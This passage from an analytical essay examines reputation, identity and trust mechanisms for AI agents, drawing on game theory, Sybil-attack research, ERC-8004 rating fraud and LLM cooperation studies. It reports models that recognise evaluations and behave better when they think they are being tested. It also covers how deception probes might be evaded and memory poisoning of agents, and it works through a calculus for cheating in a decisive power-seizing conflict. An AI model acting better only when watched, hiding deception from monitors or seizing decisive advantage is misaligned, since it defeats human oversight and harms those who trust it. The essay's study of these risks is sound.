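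Models can also recognise tests without any special training. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer and more capable models are probably at least as good at this.

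Recognising a test can change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, which fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be facing a test, and it broke fewer rules when it mentioned this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

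An opportunistic model that can't tell tests from real work has to treat every task as a possible test. Suppose it knows that one task in ten is a test. Each act of cheating then has a 10% chance of exposure, which is below the threshold of about 22% needed to deter the opportunist in the first section's example. Evaluators could run more tests or raise the penalty for failing one, but if the model can recognise the tests, neither gives it any reason to behave well on the other tasks.

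Evaluators can also examine a model's reasoning and internal workings, which nobody can do with a builder. The UK AI Security Institute finds that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Internal signals might be harder to fake. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model misbehaved somewhat more often after researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Evaluators can use this method to estimate how much of a model's good behaviour depends on detecting that it is being tested.

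A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built one that caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests of a Llama model, at a setting that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. If those figures held in use, honest responses would pass roughly 20 to 100 times as often as deceptive ones, far better than the three-to-one ratio that committed trustees needed in the trust game.

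A deception probe tests a response, so an opportunist that has no reason to deceive anyone yet will pass. Developers could also make the probe unreliable by training a model until the probe stops detecting deception, since the model might learn to hide its deception instead of stopping. A probe is more informative if developers keep it out of training and use it when the model faces a real temptation to deceive.

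## Shedding and multiplying identities

A builder who disappears with a deposit can reopen the next week under another name, and customers who look him up will find no complaints. Changing names online takes only a few keystrokes. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an internet support group. When the members found out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and later told another group that she was dying of AIDS.

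In the first section's calculation, an exposed cheat could lose no more than the price of a new identity. If new identities are free, the only remaining penalty is the bad treatment that all newcomers receive, including honest ones.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

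| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

After each round, a share α of the players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name before any round and then looks exactly like a new arrival.

If names were permanent, a mild rule would stop players from cheating. Each player would cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly last round, and defect against anyone who didn't. A cheat gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, when its partner defects. If α is 10%, the cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so its expected loss is 1.8, which is more than it gained.

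This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can take the extra 1 and be welcomed as a newcomer under a new name in the next round. Players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone as soon as anybody cheats. That would deter deliberate cheating, but one person who hits the wrong key, or who enjoys wrecking things, would end cooperation for all. Making the punishment temporary doesn't help in a large population. If 10,000 players each slip once in 1,000 rounds, about ten of them slip every round, so the punishment never ends.

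Cooperation recovers if established players treat newcomers badly. Under a convention that Friedman and Resnick call *paying your dues*, a newcomer who meets a veteran in good standing cooperates while the veteran defects. The newcomer gets −1 and the veteran gets 2, whereas each would get 1 if both cooperated. A cheat who changes names becomes a newcomer and has to go through this again.

Veterans don't need to collect dues in every round. Suppose α is 10% and mistakes are rare enough to ignore. In a round when veterans collect dues, a cheat with a new name loses 2 if it meets a veteran, which happens 90% of the time. It loses 1 if it meets another newcomer, from whom it could have collected dues under its old name. The average loss is 1.9, or 1.71 after allowing for the chance that the cheat has left the game. Cheating gains only 1, so veterans need to collect dues in only 1/1.71 of the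 rounds, or about 58%. Everyone learns which rounds these are from a public random signal.

Whenever a veteran collects dues, the pair earn 1 between them instead of 2. The average payoff per player is therefore

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under full cooperation. At α = 10% it is about 0.95. The table shows how the burden falls.

| Players replaced each round | Rounds in which veterans collect dues | Newcomer's first round | Veteran's average round | Average payoff |
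|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | −0.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 58% | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 69% | −0.11 | 1.14 | 0.89 |

The loss to society from free names is thus fairly small, but it falls on honest newcomers. At α = 10%, a newcomer's expected payoff in its first round is slightly below zero, compared with 1 in a society that trusts newcomers. Players who stay for the average ten rounds recover about half of this shortfall by collecting dues from later arrivals, while those who leave after one round recover nothing. Because the convention deters cheating, almost everyone who pays dues is innocent.

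The convention also penalizes a scrupulous veteran. In the model, a veteran that cooperates with a newcomer when dues are owed breaks the rule and loses its good standing. It gives up a payoff of 1 immediately and then has to start again as a newcomer, which lowers its expected payoff by another 1.

In practice, dues can be milder. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and collectors of Magic playing cards who expect a trader without a reputation to send a card first. A scrupulous collector can insist on this and then send the promised card in return, so an honest newcomer loses nothing. But such dues hardly penalize a cheat who returns under a new name either, unless newcomers have to go first many times before anyone trusts them to go second.

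Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention, including any that spares newcomers, can do noticeably better when the population is large, mistakes sometimes happen and α is below 30%. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A cheat who changes names gets whatever newcomers get. To deter cheating, veterans must on average expect enough more than newcomers to outweigh the gain of 1.
2. It would be fairer to mistreat newcomers only after somebody has cheated. But in a large population somebody has always just defected, if only by mistake, and one more defection hardly changes how newcomers fare.
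3. The least wasteful way to create the gap is for veterans to take from newcomers, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses. If newcomers instead start with low-stakes dealings, nobody gains what they lose.

### Charging for names, or issuing only one

An entry fee makes the dues an explicit price. Players can then trust newcomers, because a cheat has to pay again for each new name. If the organiser shares the fees among the players, most honest people get their money back over time, though those who leave early do not.

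Fees work badly when some people are much richer than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players value a unit of money at 1 and wealthy players value it at 0.01. With α at 10%, players stay ten rounds on average, which is worth 10 under full cooperation. The fee has to be more than 100 to deter a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1, and no poor player would pay that much. A fee of 10, the most a poor player might accept, costs a wealthy cheat the equivalent of only 0.1, much less than the gain from cheating.

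Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single name. An intermediary issues each person at most one *once-in-a-lifetime identifier* for a given social arena, such as a site's auctions or a set of support groups. Players trust newcomers who have one and defect against anybody who uses an ordinary name. This restores almost full cooperation without fees or dues.

The identifier doesn't have to reveal who owns it. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptography with an envelope and a sheet of carbon paper. A player seals a letter containing her new pseudonym in the envelope, together with the carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not had an identifier before, signs the unopened envelope and sends it back. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, so she now has a certified pseudonym that even the intermediary cannot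 connect to her. (She should wait a while before using it, or the timing may give her away.)

Making sure that nobody gets two identities in the same arena is difficult. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive in a large system. A cheat could also borrow a friend's identity. Somebody also has to decide how wide each arena should be. A bad record is harder to escape in a wide arena, but a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys has a good reason to want two names. An honest person also has more to fear from a false accusation when no second name is available.

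### One party with many names

Some cheats use many identities at once. With these *Sybil identities*, a cheat can praise one identity from another, outvote honest reviewers or pose as several independent witnesses.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard it is to tell whether two remote strangers are separate parties. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, the only direct test is a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If the tests are not simultaneous, an attacker can pass them one by one and collect as many identities as it likes.

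Letting accepted members vouch for new ones can make the problem worse. If a new identity needs only five members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest computer can gain many identities if members don't coordinate their tests. Among 1,000 honest members, it can approach 200 groups of five in turn, using a different name each time, and end up with 200 accepted names.

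Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved a limit on how well a reputation system can detect fake identities from the pattern of ratings. They studied *symmetric* rules, which use only information about who rates whom and treat all identities alike. PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, is one example. If an attacker builds a replica of the entire network out of fake identities, one of the fakes has the same position in the replica as the most trusted agent has in the original, so a symmetric rule must give them the same score. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, notes the stronger result that no symmetric rule is completely safe even if an attacker can add only one identity.

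Rules can do better if they start from somebody the observer already trusts. Under a *max-flow* rule, trust passes along links of limited capacity. However many fakes an attacker creates, trust can reach them only through the links that honest agents have extended to the attacker. But limiting each score doesn't limit the total damage, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. If an observer trusts the attacker up to a score of 10, each of 100 fakes behind the attacker might also score 10. None outranks the attacker, but an observer who does a favour for each of them gives the attacker 100 favours. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) has a similar weakness. It limits the harm that each additional dishonest user can do, but too loosely to discourage anyone from adding more.

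*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the total that honest agents can have at risk when AI agents pay one another. Each link of trust between two agents has a capacity in money, and a payment ties up its own amount on every link along its route until the buyer reports back. A satisfied buyer releases that capacity, while a complaint uses it up permanently. In the paper's example, honest agents have extended two links worth 10 each to an attacker's side of the network. Even if the attacker's identities trust one another with 1,000 apiece, honest agents never have more than 20 at risk at once. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities.

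This protection still depends on a kind of authority, because somebody has to choose the trusted agents who provide the first links. New sellers also have to pay for their first link, so honest newcomers pay dues here too.

### A reputation market for AI agents

In January 2026 a standard called ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It lets anyone register an AI agent and others leave feedback about it, so that agents can judge strangers before paying them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Few of these agents seem to have offered a service. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed one.

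The system's only rule against false praise is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it. An owner can get round this by opening another wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing how the reviewers' wallets were first funded. A new wallet needs funds to pay transaction fees, so they identified who had first funded each reviewer's wallet, who had first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source. They ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

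| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Nearly all the feedback on BNB Smart Chain came from about 45 flagged wallets. The low price of ratings helps explain why. On Base, an owner could buy fifty ratings for less than 14 cents, and an agent that had earned fifty through honest work would look no better.

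A shared funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a company could have given two strangers their first funds. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, leaving similar scores with the same labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion. The method can miss fakes too, because a careful attacker could fund each wallet from a different source.

Fake feedback can also ruin an honest agent's reputation. The standard summary is a simple average, and the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Where agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

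The study doesn't show that anybody lost money by relying on these scores, and the sums involved were small. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents. The standard's designers also did not intend the raw average to measure trust. They expected others to build services that would filter out unreliable reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

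Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, capping the influence of each funder, and requiring proof of a real transaction for every rating. If attackers can pay themselves, proof of payment would make faking ratings only slightly more expensive. Even if every rating were genuine, an opportunist could buy an honest agent's name along with its record, because an agent's identity in the registry is a token that its owner can transfer.

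### Does an AI agent have an identity to keep?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models, even if reviewers are honest. A person has one body and one history, but such an agent combines a model's weights, a prompt that sets its role, a memory store, tools and the code that connects them. Its operator can replace any of these overnight without changing the agent's name. Hu and colleagues compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, in whom different personalities may be in control at different times.

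They describe several ways to exploit this. An operator can build an excellent record with one model, then quietly switch to a worse one. An operator whose agent has a bad record can delete it and start an identical agent under a new name. A rival can copy a trusted agent, alter the copy and benefit from the resemblance.

Small changes can greatly alter how an agent behaves. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, attackers planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate by sending them only ordinary queries. So an agent's past behavior may be a poor guide to its future behavior even if its owner has changed nothing.

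Their argument is less convincing on punishment. They say a bad reputation can't deter an agent that doesn't suffer, whose weights stay fixed while it works, and whose memory others can erase. But the players in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations didn't suffer or learn during their lives either. Reputation worked there because strategies that earned less left fewer offspring. Likewise, an owner who loses customers because of a dishonest agent has a reason to replace it. A model can also take its reputation into account without any change to its weights if it can read its record before starting a task.

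Hu and colleagues also overstate the harm from free identities. They say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when identities are free, but in the dues-paying society above, cooperation kept 95% of its value. A better objection is that agents may come and go much faster than people. An agent created for one task and deleted an hour later is always a newcomer. It would pay dues in its only dealing and never earn them back, so its record has to belong to something that lasts longer.

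### Who should hold the record?

A record can deter bad behaviour and help others predict what an agent will do. With people, the individual to deter is also the one to predict, but with AI agents the two can differ. An owner decides how the agent runs and keeps the profits, so a record is a better deterrent if it follows the owner. The agent's behaviour depends on its *configuration*, meaning its particular model, prompt, memory and tools, so others can predict it better from a record that follows the configuration. Rewards for conduct should therefore go to the owner, while rewards for character make sense only if they follow the configuration.

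Hu and colleagues accept that holding owners responsible works while owners are easy to identify. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, because the human at the end of the chain will barely understand what happened. They expect it to fail completely for agents with no owner, and point to programs that already control their own blockchain wallets. However, nobody has to deal with an ownerless agent. Others could treat ownerless agents as Friedman and Resnick's players treat someone without a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, though this would also penalize scrupulous ones. Owners would also need identities that they can't easily shed, since a cheat could otherwise set up a new company for each fraud.

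Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) for "algorithmic corporations", which AIs would run and humans would own. Such a corporation could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, so it would have something to lose.

If the record is attached to a model version, even an agent created a minute ago can start with a long record, because experience with one copy is evidence about the others. Many agents would share such records, since Hu and colleagues note that most of the agents in one recent index rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. But a shared record gives each owner almost no reason to prevent cheating. Suppose 1,000 owners each run a copy, and one owner's copy cheats for a gain of 2. If every owner loses 0.01 in trade when the cheating is discovered, the total loss is 10, but the cheating owner loses only 0.01.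 Honest copies also suffer for what other owners' copies do. The model's developer does have good reason to prevent the cheating.

A *bond* is a deposit that an owner forfeits if the agent cheats. If cheating gains 2, as in the first section, and has a 50% chance of being exposed, any bond above 4 deters it, even if the agent will never deal with anyone again. An honest owner loses only the use of the money until it is returned, so a bond is cheaper than an entry fee of the same size. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomic, but object that this is economic regulation, not reputation. The distinction matters little to a customer who wants to avoid being cheated, but more to a scrupulous agent, because a bond rewards conduct and so gives the agent no advantage over an opportunist with the same deposit.

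Friedman and Resnick point out that bonds, unlike entry fees, need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. If that authority makes mistakes, honest owners can lose their deposits. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025) studied blockchain systems in which participants can forfeit deposits for attacking services they have agreed to protect. They proved that no rule for confiscating deposits can deter both an attacker who uses several identities in the attack and one who keeps some of them out of it.

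Verifying an agent's configuration directly addresses the swapping of parts. Hu and colleagues favour this remedy, combined with constant monitoring and automatic shutdown of agents that deviate. They consider work by Lin and colleagues (2025) the most serious attempt so far. Their method uses cryptography to prove that an agent's configuration is unchanged without revealing it. Any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would then trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.

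The hard part is deciding what counts as a change. An agent's memory may change with every conversation, and if each new memory reset its reputation, it would never build one up. But if the system ignores memory, it will miss the planted memories described above. Verification also shows only that an agent is the same as before, so it can't rule out an agent that was always waiting for a large enough temptation.

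Most current proposals for agent identifiers avoid this difficulty by identifying something simpler. Hu and colleagues review a number of them:

- Chan and colleagues (2024) propose lasting identifiers, comparable to the tail numbers of aircraft, that would come with safety certificates, the deployer's identity and a history of incidents.
- Under Google's A2A protocol, agents publish descriptions that their operators write themselves, and the protocol deliberately keeps their inner workings private.
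- South and colleagues (2025) would let an agent prove who has authorised it to act.
- *Soulbound tokens* are credentials that their holders cannot transfer, which would stop owners from selling a good name.

Hu and colleagues object that all of these identify the container without checking its contents. An aircraft, by contrast, can't change its engines in flight, and mechanics who modify it leave traces and need fresh approval. This criticism is fair if the identifier is supposed to predict behaviour. But an identifier that reliably leads to an owner with money at stake can still deter cheating, even if the contents are unchecked.

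### Copies and mergers

Hu and colleagues treat copying a trusted agent as a form of laundering. That is right if the copier has altered the agent or only imitated it from the outside. But an exact copy with the same prompt, memory and tools should be about as honest as the original, and making it build a reputation from scratch would waste what others already know about it.

If copies of an agent inherit its record, their owner can exploit that record many times at once. Suppose an agent's good name is worth 9 in future business and cheating gains 2. A single agent that is certain to be exposed has no reason to cheat. But if the owner makes ten copies and all of them cheat before the first complaint appears, the owner gains 20 and loses only 9. One remedy is to treat all the copies as a single account and limit the total that others can have at risk with them at any time, as Zhang and colleagues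 do with trust links. In this example, the limit would have to keep the combined gain below 9.

How a copy behaves may also depend on what it thinks it is. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Douglas and colleagues (2026) in which changing what a model identified with, such as a single running instance or the weights that all copies share, affected its behaviour as much as changing its goals. A copy that identifies with all the others might protect their shared reputation as its own. One that identifies only with the current conversation lacks this reason not to cheat, but scruples would restrain it just as well.

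Mergers raise the opposite problem, because one agent ends up with two histories. Suppose an agent with 100 honest dealings absorbs the memory and customers of another that cheated in 20 of its 100. If the new agent can choose which record to keep, a cheat can hide its past by merging with a clean partner. If the system pools the records, a cheating rate of 20% becomes 10%. The merged agent should inherit everything that either agent owed, as merged companies generally do, in order to deter cheating. Observers who want to predict its behaviour also need to know which model, prompt and memories survived, since the 20 frauds are weak evidence about the new agent if the parts that caused them are gone.

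## Single meetings, final rounds and very large stakes

A carpet dealer sells a tourist a machine-made rug as a handmade one. The two will never meet again, but the fraud could still lose the dealer sales if the tourist posts a review and other tourists stay away. The dealer loses nothing if nobody ever finds out how the rug was made, however long he stays in business. He also loses nothing if he is closing the shop tomorrow, even if every tourist in town reads the review.

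Single meetings, final rounds and very large stakes need different remedies, though people often call them all one-shot interactions. In the break-even condition from the first section, g < q · d · v/(1 − d), a dealer whose fraud nobody discovers has a q of zero. Better records would restrain him by raising q. They would make no difference to a dealer who is about to close, because his d is zero.

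### Strangers who leave a record

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game in which no two players meet twice. Each player alternates between donor and recipient, and everyone can see what everyone else has done. The *discount factor*, γ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If the game may stop after any round, the chance of another round discounts future payoffs in the same way.

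Suppose that donors help everyone except those who have wrongly refused to help somebody.

1. A donor who helps pays c now.
2. In the next round, this player is a recipient with a clean record and receives b, which is worth γb today.
3. A donor who refuses saves c, but nobody ever helps that player again.

Each turn of giving and then receiving is therefore worth γb − c, and helping pays if

γ ≥ c/b.

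With b = 3 and c = 1, γ must be at least one third. Two players who meet each other in every round face the same threshold, so a complete public record can fully replace repeated meetings between the same two players. An incomplete record makes cooperation harder. If others learn of a refusal only half the time, the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.56.

Zhu and colleagues also consider a version in which only the recipient sees what the donor did and then tells everyone else. If recipients report truthfully, the threshold is still c/b. But if donors ignore the reports or recipients lie, nobody has a reason to help, so universal refusal is also an equilibrium. A record therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If only the donor and recipient ever know what the donor did, refusal is the only equilibrium, even in a game that never ends.

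### How a known ending unravels cooperation

Cooperation also fails if everybody knows which round will be the last, and Zhu and colleagues show that this happens even with a complete public record. The reason is *backward induction*, or working out the last round first, which also stops two known opportunists from cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the last of 100 rounds, no donor helps, whatever the recipient's record. A clean record will therefore bring no help in round 100, so no donor helps in round 99 to keep one, and so on back to the first round.

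The problem is that the players know when the game will end, not that it is short or long. A game with a 99% chance of continuing after each round also lasts 100 rounds on average, and 99% is far above the threshold of one third.

Real people seldom reason all the way back to round 1. In the experiment that mixed a public goods game with gifts, contributions collapsed only after players learned that there would be no more rounds of giving. Kreps and colleagues showed that a small chance that a partner has real principles can also delay the unravelling of cooperation.

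A scrupulous agent is more valuable when everyone knows which round is the last, provided others recognise that it is scrupulous. Suppose two players repeat the first section's trust game exactly ten times. An opportunistic trustee would keep all 12 in the last round, so a trustor who foresees this keeps the 4. The trustee then has no reason to return anything in the ninth round, so the trustor keeps the 4 then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The opportunist therefore earns nothing. A trustee whom the trustor knows to be scrupulous would return half even in the last round, so it earns 6 in each round and 60 in total.

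### Prizes too large for reputation to protect

With v = 1, d = 0.9 and q = 0.5, an agent that cheats can expect to lose 4.5. That is enough to deter it from taking a prize of 2 but not a prize of 10. Even if exposure were certain, the expected loss would be only 9. With q still at 0.5, the agent would be deterred from taking the prize of 10 only if it expected more than 20 further rounds instead of nine, or expected to lose more than 2.2 a round from bad treatment instead of 1.

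Partners who have watched an opportunist refuse many times to cheat for a gain of 2 know almost nothing about whether it will cheat for a gain of 10.

One remedy is to divide the prize. A customer who has to entrust a builder with 10 can pay in three equal instalments, handing over the second and third only after the builder has finished the previous stage. The builder then never holds more than about 3.3 that he hasn't earned, which is below the limit of 4.5. But control of a company can't be divided into harmless instalments, and neither can a market with room for only one firm.

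The danger is greatest in a decisive conflict, where the winner no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Suppose an agent that cheats successfully gains 100 and leaves nobody able to retaliate, while one that fails loses the full 9 that its reputation is worth. If s is the chance of success, an agent gains on average by cheating when 100s > 9(1 − s), or when s is above about 8%. Rivals who expect such a contest have little reason to trust each other beforehand, so cooperation can unravel backward from a decisive conflict just as it does from a final round.

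A scrupulous agent could attract allies before the contest, because they would want a leader who would keep its promises after winning. But they would need to be very sure of its character. An ally who gains 2 if the leader keeps its word and loses 100 if it doesn't should join only if the chance of honesty is above 98%. Past conduct can hardly provide that much confidence when nobody has faced a comparable temptation before.

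### Why are people honest with strangers?

People often behave well even when they have no reputation to protect. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign country you will never visit again. In the laboratory, many people also give money away in the anonymous *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, explain cooperation in single meetings as a by-product of reciprocity. In their simulations, agents decided whether to cooperate without knowing for certain whether they would meet their partner again. Agents lost more by mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting than by making the opposite mistake, so selection favoured those that cooperated even when the signs pointed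 to a single meeting.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), replying to a critic, illustrate the difference with a stranger at an airport who wants to share your cab. You refuse, and he turns out to be the chair of a department that might have hired you. Suppose you lose 1 by sharing if you never meet again, and 10 by refusing if you do. If p is the chance of meeting again, you should share when 10p > 1 − p, which is when p is above about 9%. So you should share the cab even if you are 85% sure you will never see the stranger again.

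*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) gives a more general version of the earlier objection that people could refuse at first and cooperate only if the other person turns up again. In the cab example, if a new acquaintance forgives the bad start, waiting might lose only 1 instead of 10, and sharing the cab at once is then worthwhile only if p is above 50%. Delton and colleagues' explanation therefore works best where first impressions are hard to repair.

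Akdeniz and van Veelen noted that reciprocity also works better for small favours than for large ones, because large ones come up less often. Suppose two people have a 90% chance of meeting again after each meeting, but only one meeting in 50 offers a chance to do the other a big favour. They can expect nine more meetings but only 0.18 more big favours. If the giver of a big favour loses 10 units and the recipient gains 30, exchanging more of them in future is worth about 3.6 units to each person, which is too little to justify giving up 10 now.

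Zimmermann and Efferson (2016) state their conclusion in their title, *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. The cab example shows what "unbiased" and "fragile" could mean. Someone who shares when the chance of meeting again is 15% isn't biased towards generosity, because sharing is the better bet. The result is fragile because a forgiving stranger is enough to reverse it.

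These objections leave room for the commitment theory of Frank and others, in which people are honest with strangers because an honest disposition attracts partners. An agent that can tell exactly when a dealing is its last should lose any generosity that comes from uncertainty, but should keep a real commitment to honesty.

Today's language models show no sign of a generous habit when told to pursue their own interests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, for a single round with no history. The five newer models defected nearly every time, while GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had instructed every model to maximise its own points, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat a stranger without that instruction.

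### Escrow, contracts and mediators

Agents who can't rely on past records or future dealings can change the deal itself. In *escrow*, a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. In the trust game, an escrow agent could receive the 12 and pay 6 to each player, so the trustee never has a chance to keep everything. This works in a final round and between strangers, but it assumes that the escrow agent is honest and can tell whether each side has performed. Honesty is a large assumption, because an escrow agent handling 1,000 such deals at once holds 12,000, which may be far more than its reputation is worth.

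A *contract* can make cheating unprofitable while leaving the money with the players. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting in return, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. This assumes that a court can tell who defected and that the defector can pay.

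A *mediator* plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to, following a rule that everybody knows in advance. It might cooperate if both players have delegated to it and defect if only one has. Delegating is then safe, because the mediator never cooperates with a player who hasn't delegated. The players need to be sure that the mediator will follow its rule.

Tewolde and colleagues let the models design their own contracts and mediators, vote on the proposals and then play. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, the models scored 0.07 without any help, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. When the researchers simulated a population in which better-performing models replaced worse ones, scores under both arrangements came close to 1. The models had the most trouble with the trust game, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed contracts that would support cooperation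 83% of the time and the other models did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

All these arrangements reward conduct, so they protect a scrupulous agent from being cheated, but an opportunist who signs the same contract does just as well. They also need somebody strong enough to enforce them, so they fail in a conflict whose winner can ignore the courts.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make a commitment that people can't, because others can read them before dealing with them. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, define the equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player could earn more by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit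 this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs match, so both players earn 3. If a player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single meeting between strangers who have no record of past behavior and no future dealings. This remains true if the payoff for betraying a cooperator rises from 5 to 5,000, because a cheat can't collect that payoff when the opponent's program also defects.

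This program is impractical because it defects if the other program contains even a single extra space. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes several attempts to do better. Barasz and colleagues (2014) designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, but these work only in a specially built logical language. In a 2013 tournament for ordinary programs, analysing an opponent's code was so hard that the top three entrants ignored the code and played at random.

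Oesterheld (2019) found a more robust method, in which each program simulates the other before choosing. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each needs a small chance of stopping. A program might cooperate 5% of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise simulate the other program's response to it and copy that. If two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average and both cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2, when it could have got 3 by cooperating.

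Language models may be able to judge what a program will do by reading it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. If a trustor could recognise both honest and dishonest trustees with 88% accuracy, it would trust honest ones about seven times as often as dishonest ones, well above the three-to-one ratio that committed trustees needed in the earlier trust game.

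However, nobody had written those 239 programs to fool a language model. Inspection errors also make large prizes a problem again. If a cheat's program passes inspection 12% of the time and earns 1 otherwise, cheating earns more on average than the 3 from honest play once the prize is above about 18.

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing their opponents' code. They told some of the agents to deceive, but these agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition in the prisoner's dilemma, however, a population of deceivers was as stable as a population of cooperators. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their payoffs displaced both deceivers and cooperators. After the first meeting, the agents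 also looked less at each other's code and more at what had happened before, so these results are weaker evidence about single meetings than one might expect from the rules of the game.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced programs with short written strategies. In this version of the dictator game, the dictator either splits a sum of 60 equally or keeps it all. Glass intends the game to represent a first meeting between two civilisations, one of which holds nearly all the power. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies, four of which are shown in the table, played each other and themselves in both roles.

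| Strategy | Shared with | Received a share from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror: share with those who would share with me | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 59.1 |
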